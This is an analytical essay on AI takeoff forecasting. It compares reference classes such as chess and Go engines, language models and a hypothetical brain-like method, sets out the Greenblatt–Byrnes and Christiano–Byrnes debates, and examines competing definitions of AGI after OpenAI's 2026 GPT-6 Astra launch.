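*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses the human range to set one important rate. The model estimates how long AI will take to get from an *automated coder*, which can replace a company's entire programming staff, to superintelligence. After programming, the main skill left to automate is *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results.

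In the model, AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute, the same rate that Greenblatt estimates. The forecasters set this rate based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. They therefore use the measured skills as a reference class, assuming that research taste will improve about as fast. This may be too optimistic if most of those skills have answers that are easy to check. For example, METR found that models have improved at designing AI evaluations, but researchers still considered none of the designs useful.

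The choice of reference class has a large effect on how fast AI's research taste improves in the model. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher, so each standard deviation (SD) is worth a factor of about 1.5. AI's research taste would therefore improve 1.7-fold with each order of magnitude (OOM) at 1.2 SDs per OOM, and 3.6-fold at AlphaGo Zero's 3 SDs per OOM.

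Better taste speeds up research, which produces better AI with better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs the doublings get faster instead. In the forecasters' previous model, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years at the new ratio and just over three at the old one. (The full model also includes more chips and better programming, so its takeoffs are faster than this.)

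Most of this change came from the new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. Evidence about the human range therefore made the predicted takeoff slower, although people often cite the same kind of evidence for a fast takeoff. Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the rest of the economy.

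Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. These revisions bring forward the expected start of takeoff but don't directly change its expected length, though in the model early starts tend to go with fast takeoffs.

### When AI does the research

The rates above come mostly from a period when people did the research. A master-level chess program didn't help its programmers write a better one, but a foundation model at the level of a good AI researcher could help build its successor, so $g$ may rise just as AI gets to the top of the human range. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme version, a runaway loop in which each AI quickly develops a better one.

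Davidson's model includes a milder version. If AI takes over a share $x$ of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least $1/(1-x)$. AI can also do much more of the automated work than people did, and Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is $1/(1-x)^3$. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research two to eight times as productive at first, before new ideas became harder to find.

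In *Takeoff Forecast*, the predecessor of the December model, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explicitly estimated how long each step would take at the human-era rate, with only people doing the research. They then divided those times by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. Their central estimates without AI's help were 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, 19 more to a researcher far beyond any person, and 95 more to superintelligence, for a total of 118 years. They expected AI to make progress 5 times as fast at the start and 2,000 times as fast at the end, which shortened the whole sequence to about a year. That result depends almost entirely on the speedups, which they based largely on judgment.

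Greenblatt suggests using the most recent crossing as a yardstick. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, and the following year brings five years' worth of ordinary progress. AI would then advance by

$$\frac{5}{2} = 2.5$$

times that distance beyond the best researchers. But AI may already have been speeding up research during the crossing. If the crossing took one year at three times the ordinary pace, it represents three years of ordinary progress, and the advance is only $5/3 \approx 1.7$ times the distance. Without this correction, the forecaster counts the speedup twice. The short traversal times of recent foundation models need the same correction, to the extent that earlier models helped to build them.

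More researchers may not help much if there are too few chips to run experiments on. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that making programming about 100 times faster would make research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further, assuming, partly for simplicity, that progress in algorithms depends only on the computation available for experiments. On that assumption, adding a million AI researchers wouldn't change the rate of progress, and progress would slow if the supply of chips grew more slowly.

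The disagreement also affects how many years apart different skills cross the human range. Greenblatt's median guess is that AI companies would gain 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates their research. At the ordinary rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, that would take five years. A skill that would have crossed five years after the others could then cross one year after them, if it improves with effective compute and isn't held up by a lack of robots or new data. If chips are the bottleneck, the gap would still be about five years.

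## The dispute over which systems belong in the class

The people who argue about which past systems belong in the reference class mostly accept the same measurements. They disagree about what kind of system general AI will be, and so about which past systems resemble it.

### Why a new kind of AI might still be slow

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects someone to discover a new kind of AI that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years. Greenblatt's reply in the comments is perhaps the best recent case for still using the record of older systems as evidence. He thinks that even an AI very different from a language model would take a reasonable amount of time to cross the human range, as chess and Go programs did.

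His main reason is that developers rarely find the most efficient version of a method first. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's models took years of research. A weak version of the new method would come first, and developers would use it where they could, perhaps combined with a language model. Its effects would then partly blend into existing trends.

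This argument asks less of chess and Go than Grace's did. It doesn't need the 49 years, which owed a lot to slow growth in computing power. It needs only the long stretch in which programs were better than beginners and worse than champions. Greenblatt puts a skilled person 2 SDs above the median and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 SDs above. At AlphaGo Zero's rate of progress, he estimates, going from one to the other takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. At the 1.2 SDs per OOM that he expects in practice, it takes

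$$\frac{7.5 - 2}{1.2} \approx 4.6$$

OOMs, or nearly 40,000 times as much.

AlphaZero is a difficult case for this view because it passed through the whole human range in chess in under a day. Greenblatt can answer that weaker chess programs had come decades earlier, and that he predicts the same pattern for general AI. It would be strong evidence against his view if a new method, with no weaker version before it, beat the best people in many fields within weeks of first doing anything useful.

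### One model for many jobs

Other writers think foundation models should replace chess and Go in the forecast. They are partly replying to Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described general intelligence as something many separate AI services would provide together, a model known as comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) interprets the report as describing a future in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads slowly through the economy. Barnett allows that Drexler may not have intended this.

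Training a model from scratch for every task made sense when training took little compute, but it makes little sense when a good model takes $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Barnett uses invented costs to compare automating tasks separately with adapting one general model. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them over decades. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Anyone who can afford the first task can soon afford the rest, so AI goes quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

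The conclusion depends on the general model being cheap to adapt to each task. If the model cost $500 billion and each task another $500 billion, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion and automation would again spread gradually. AI companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries suggests that adaptation is not trivially cheap. If each new occupation still needs its own large training effort, foundation models will be closer to a collection of specialised systems than Barnett thinks.

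Barnett doesn't expect an instant jump either, because generality comes in degrees and each GPT model was more general than the last. He guesses that 5 to 10 orders of magnitude of training computation separate a model that can automate a few valuable tasks from one that can automate nearly everything. If the gap is at the low end of that range, he would expect a fast takeoff as defined by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

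Parts of Drexler's picture still hold. Generalist models cost more to run than specialised ones, so Barnett expects companies to shrink and specialise their copies for simple jobs such as translation. A commenter on Barnett's post objected to his crediting Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs, arguing that copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and largely the same values, so they are closer to one unified system. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies towards long-term goals. They disagreed about how copies will behave, but neither doubted that one trained model now does many jobs, which is what matters for the reference class.

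### Language models as the old Go engines

Byrnes would leave language models out of the class as well. He compares them to the Go engines before AlphaGo, which played respectably within the human range until a different method overtook them.

His evidence for a better method is the human brain. A single brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, so he infers that a fairly simple learning method exists that nobody has found. Language models, in his account, get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which quickly gets them to what people already know and then stops helping. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive until late, and the same method that got it to human understanding would then take it further with little extra work.

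Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the new method's first impressive results and superintelligence, whereas he reads the scenario *AI 2027* as assuming millions. He thinks one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level system. He put the method's arrival "probably 5 to 25 years" away, with little confidence.

People can doubt language models without expecting a sudden takeoff. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the alternative favoured by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His design predicts a compressed summary of its data instead of the next word or pixel. That doesn't imply that such a system would cross the human range in weeks.

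Byrnes proposed a test of whether AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists. An AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. He expects that language models will never do this, even with better scaffolds and training, and wrote that "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon".

Mathematical results from 2026 have already weakened one of Byrnes's supporting claims. If existing human knowledge is the ceiling for language models, they shouldn't settle problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and Alpöge proved it with Claude the following year. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools comparable to search engines, which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes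 proof, even though staff steered the search for it.

A weaker claim could still be true despite these results. In an online exchange with Christiano in about 2023, Byrnes described language models as very good at recombining concepts that people already have, but poor at inventing new ones and building on them indefinitely. The proofs may be very sophisticated recombinations. Models also have reliable ways to catch their own mistakes in mathematics, which they lack when running a company.

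In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes still attributes most of LLMs' capabilities to imitation. One reader summarizes his argument as saying that reinforcement learning may mainly make a model better at choosing when to use strategies it has already learned from text. Even if this is right, it doesn't show how capable those strategies can make a model.

Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) leaves open whether someone could build a language model that keeps learning by repeatedly retraining itself. If such a system took over whole jobs, Byrnes could call it the new method and Greenblatt could call it an improved language model. The result would count against one of them only if they had agreed on the label beforehand.

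### The argument over revenue

In that exchange, Christiano tried to test views about takeoff before it happens. He argued that if takeoff is slow, general AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, AI will earn less than that beforehand, but people who expect a fast takeoff seldom say how much less. Christiano supplied a range for them, from $10 million (ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion, with every factor of ten equally likely.

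On that guess, the chance that revenue reaches *R* million dollars a year before a fast takeoff is

$$q(R) = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(R/10)}{6}.$$

A slow takeoff is almost certain to pass each of these levels, so passing one multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff over a fast one by $1/q(R)$. Christiano put 2023 revenue from "general and giant deep learning systems" at about $1 billion, which covered a third of the range and multiplied the odds by 1.5.

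Byrnes rejected the procedure. He said language models aren't early AGI, so he can't use his expectation of a fast takeoff to predict what they will earn. He saw this as no more a flaw in his view than it is a flaw in the law of conservation of energy that it can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. To forecast revenue, he would look at what the models can do and how big the markets are.

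Christiano replied that the two subjects can't stay separate once revenue is high enough. If other AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, takeoff has been slow in the sense that matters, and AGI may no longer be the thing to worry about. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that other AI won't transform the world first. Byrnes said "Fair enough", and suggested that language models might level off with an effect no greater than that of the internet or the car.

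Christiano then asked where the plateau was, and why AI that could earn $1 trillion couldn't earn $10 trillion. Byrnes answered that AI's ability to earn $1 billion, at least, had never been in doubt, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and people had used poor machine translation since the 1990s. Christiano didn't think it had been obvious that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or help programmers. He had raised his probability that scaled-up deep learning would soon transform the world from 25% to 50%. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by the models' abilities had to update, but thought the revenue figure was no reason to update further.

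The table shows how much the results depend on where a fast takeoff could begin. The second pair of columns uses an invented alternative closer to Byrnes's reply, in which AI is sure to earn $100 billion first and a fast takeoff could begin anywhere from there to $10 trillion. Both pairs start from a 50% chance of a fast takeoff.

| Yearly revenue passed | Odds multiplier, Christiano's range | Chance of fast takeoff | Odds multiplier, later range | Chance of fast takeoff |
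| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 33% | 1 | 50% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 14% | 2 | 33% |

Christiano was therefore right that present systems can test Byrnes's view, and Byrnes was right that $1 billion in revenue was a weak test. Byrnes's theory of intelligence doesn't predict revenue, but his forecast of a fast takeoff does once revenue is high enough. On his answer, though, most of the test comes late, when there may be little time to act on the result.

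Christiano's view would also be less plausible if developers kept scaling up general models but revenue levelled off well below the trillions, because the models would then look much less like an early stage of transformative AI.

### How much work is left after the breakthrough

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagreed about what would happen once the new method existed. Greenblatt thought developers could make its progress smoother by adding imitation of human text, much as they had used imitation in Go. Byrnes thought imitation would interfere with the method. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a module that made her repeat his words would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on public code improves them at many other things.

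Byrnes then compared language models to the older Go engines, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy holds, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then need a year or two and enormous computing resources to beat the best people. That is quite different from a sudden takeoff in an unprepared world. AlphaGo's development supports Greenblatt's point, since the program needed 19 months and a great deal of hardware to get from a low professional level to the top.

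Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who found some of these parts would therefore have a weaker AI first. Someone else objected that engineers copying a finished steam engine might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece.

Byrnes replied that a half-finished version might be useful and still impress nobody, because language models could already do whatever it did. Language models have therefore raised the level at which people start timing a crossing. If a new method took eight years to climb from beginner level to the level of language models, and one more year to pass every expert, Byrnes would count one year and Greenblatt could count nine for the same history.

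The number of years also depends on how large the first working version is, even if the width of the human range is the same. If it runs on one graphics chip, a developer can multiply its computation by 300 by renting 300 chips. If it fills the largest data centre, the same increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude takes about two years at Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient and therefore huge, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Byrnes expects them to be small.

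Scott Alexander takes a middle position in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). If language models stop improving, he expects companies to try other methods until one works, and progress to resume from where it stopped at about the same rate. Extrapolating from language models would then give a good forecast even if they never become AGI. But he notes that scaling up took most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies now have the computing power ready. A new method could therefore scale up faster than language models did, which gives Byrnes some support.

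Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the gains in language models' efficiency consisted of, and Greenblatt said that much of this was secret. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes tried to answer the question himself. If people get close to a method's maximum efficiency soon after they start using it, there will be no long series of improvements to slow a takeoff. He associates this idea with Christiano, who draws a very different conclusion about takeoff.

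One of his checks was nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggested that this might break down as

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the hardware, and better data. Beyond the Transformer itself, he thinks learning algorithms have become less than ten times as efficient since 2018. A brain-like system wouldn't rely on huge collections of human text, so he expects the gain from data to disappear too.

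He rightly calls this weak evidence, because the breakdown is a guess that fits the total and he says he has no experience of training language models. Even on his figures, the 12.5-fold gain from better algorithms and better use of hardware took years to find. A new method with a similar history might still cross the human range quickly if it began on one chip, but it would be unlikely to do so with only 30 person-years of research.

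### OpenAI's "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, adds that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

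Researchers quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to how AGI is defined. OpenAI has described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

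ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, also declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning new games in fewer actions than AI systems, and Astra ended that lead. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Much of this quarrel is about the word. The definitions set such different standards that everyone could agree on Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI:

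| Source | What AGI has to do | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Matched or beat a professional on about 21% of freelance projects |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Matched people in closed games |
| Walsh | Match all human cognitive abilities | One lasting failure at a child's task would rule it out |
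| Byrnes | Do things like building a billion-dollar company unaided | No benchmark covers this |

The freelance results count against Brockman under the charter's definition, though freelance projects are only a sample of paid work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Byrnes had predicted in 2025 that companies would use the word until it was only a marketing term.

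Other disagreements are about facts, and would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "general". They concern whether language models will go on to do whole jobs without supervision, whether a better method, if one exists, will first work on a few chips or only in a giant data centre, and whether adapting a general model to a new occupation will be cheap or expensive. Each answer affects which past systems are a good guide.

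The word still affects the measured length of takeoff, because it sets the starting date. If AI first builds a billion-dollar company without help in 2029 and far surpasses people at everything in 2030, someone who accepts Brockman's date of September 2026 will say takeoff lasted about four years, while Byrnes will say it lasted one.
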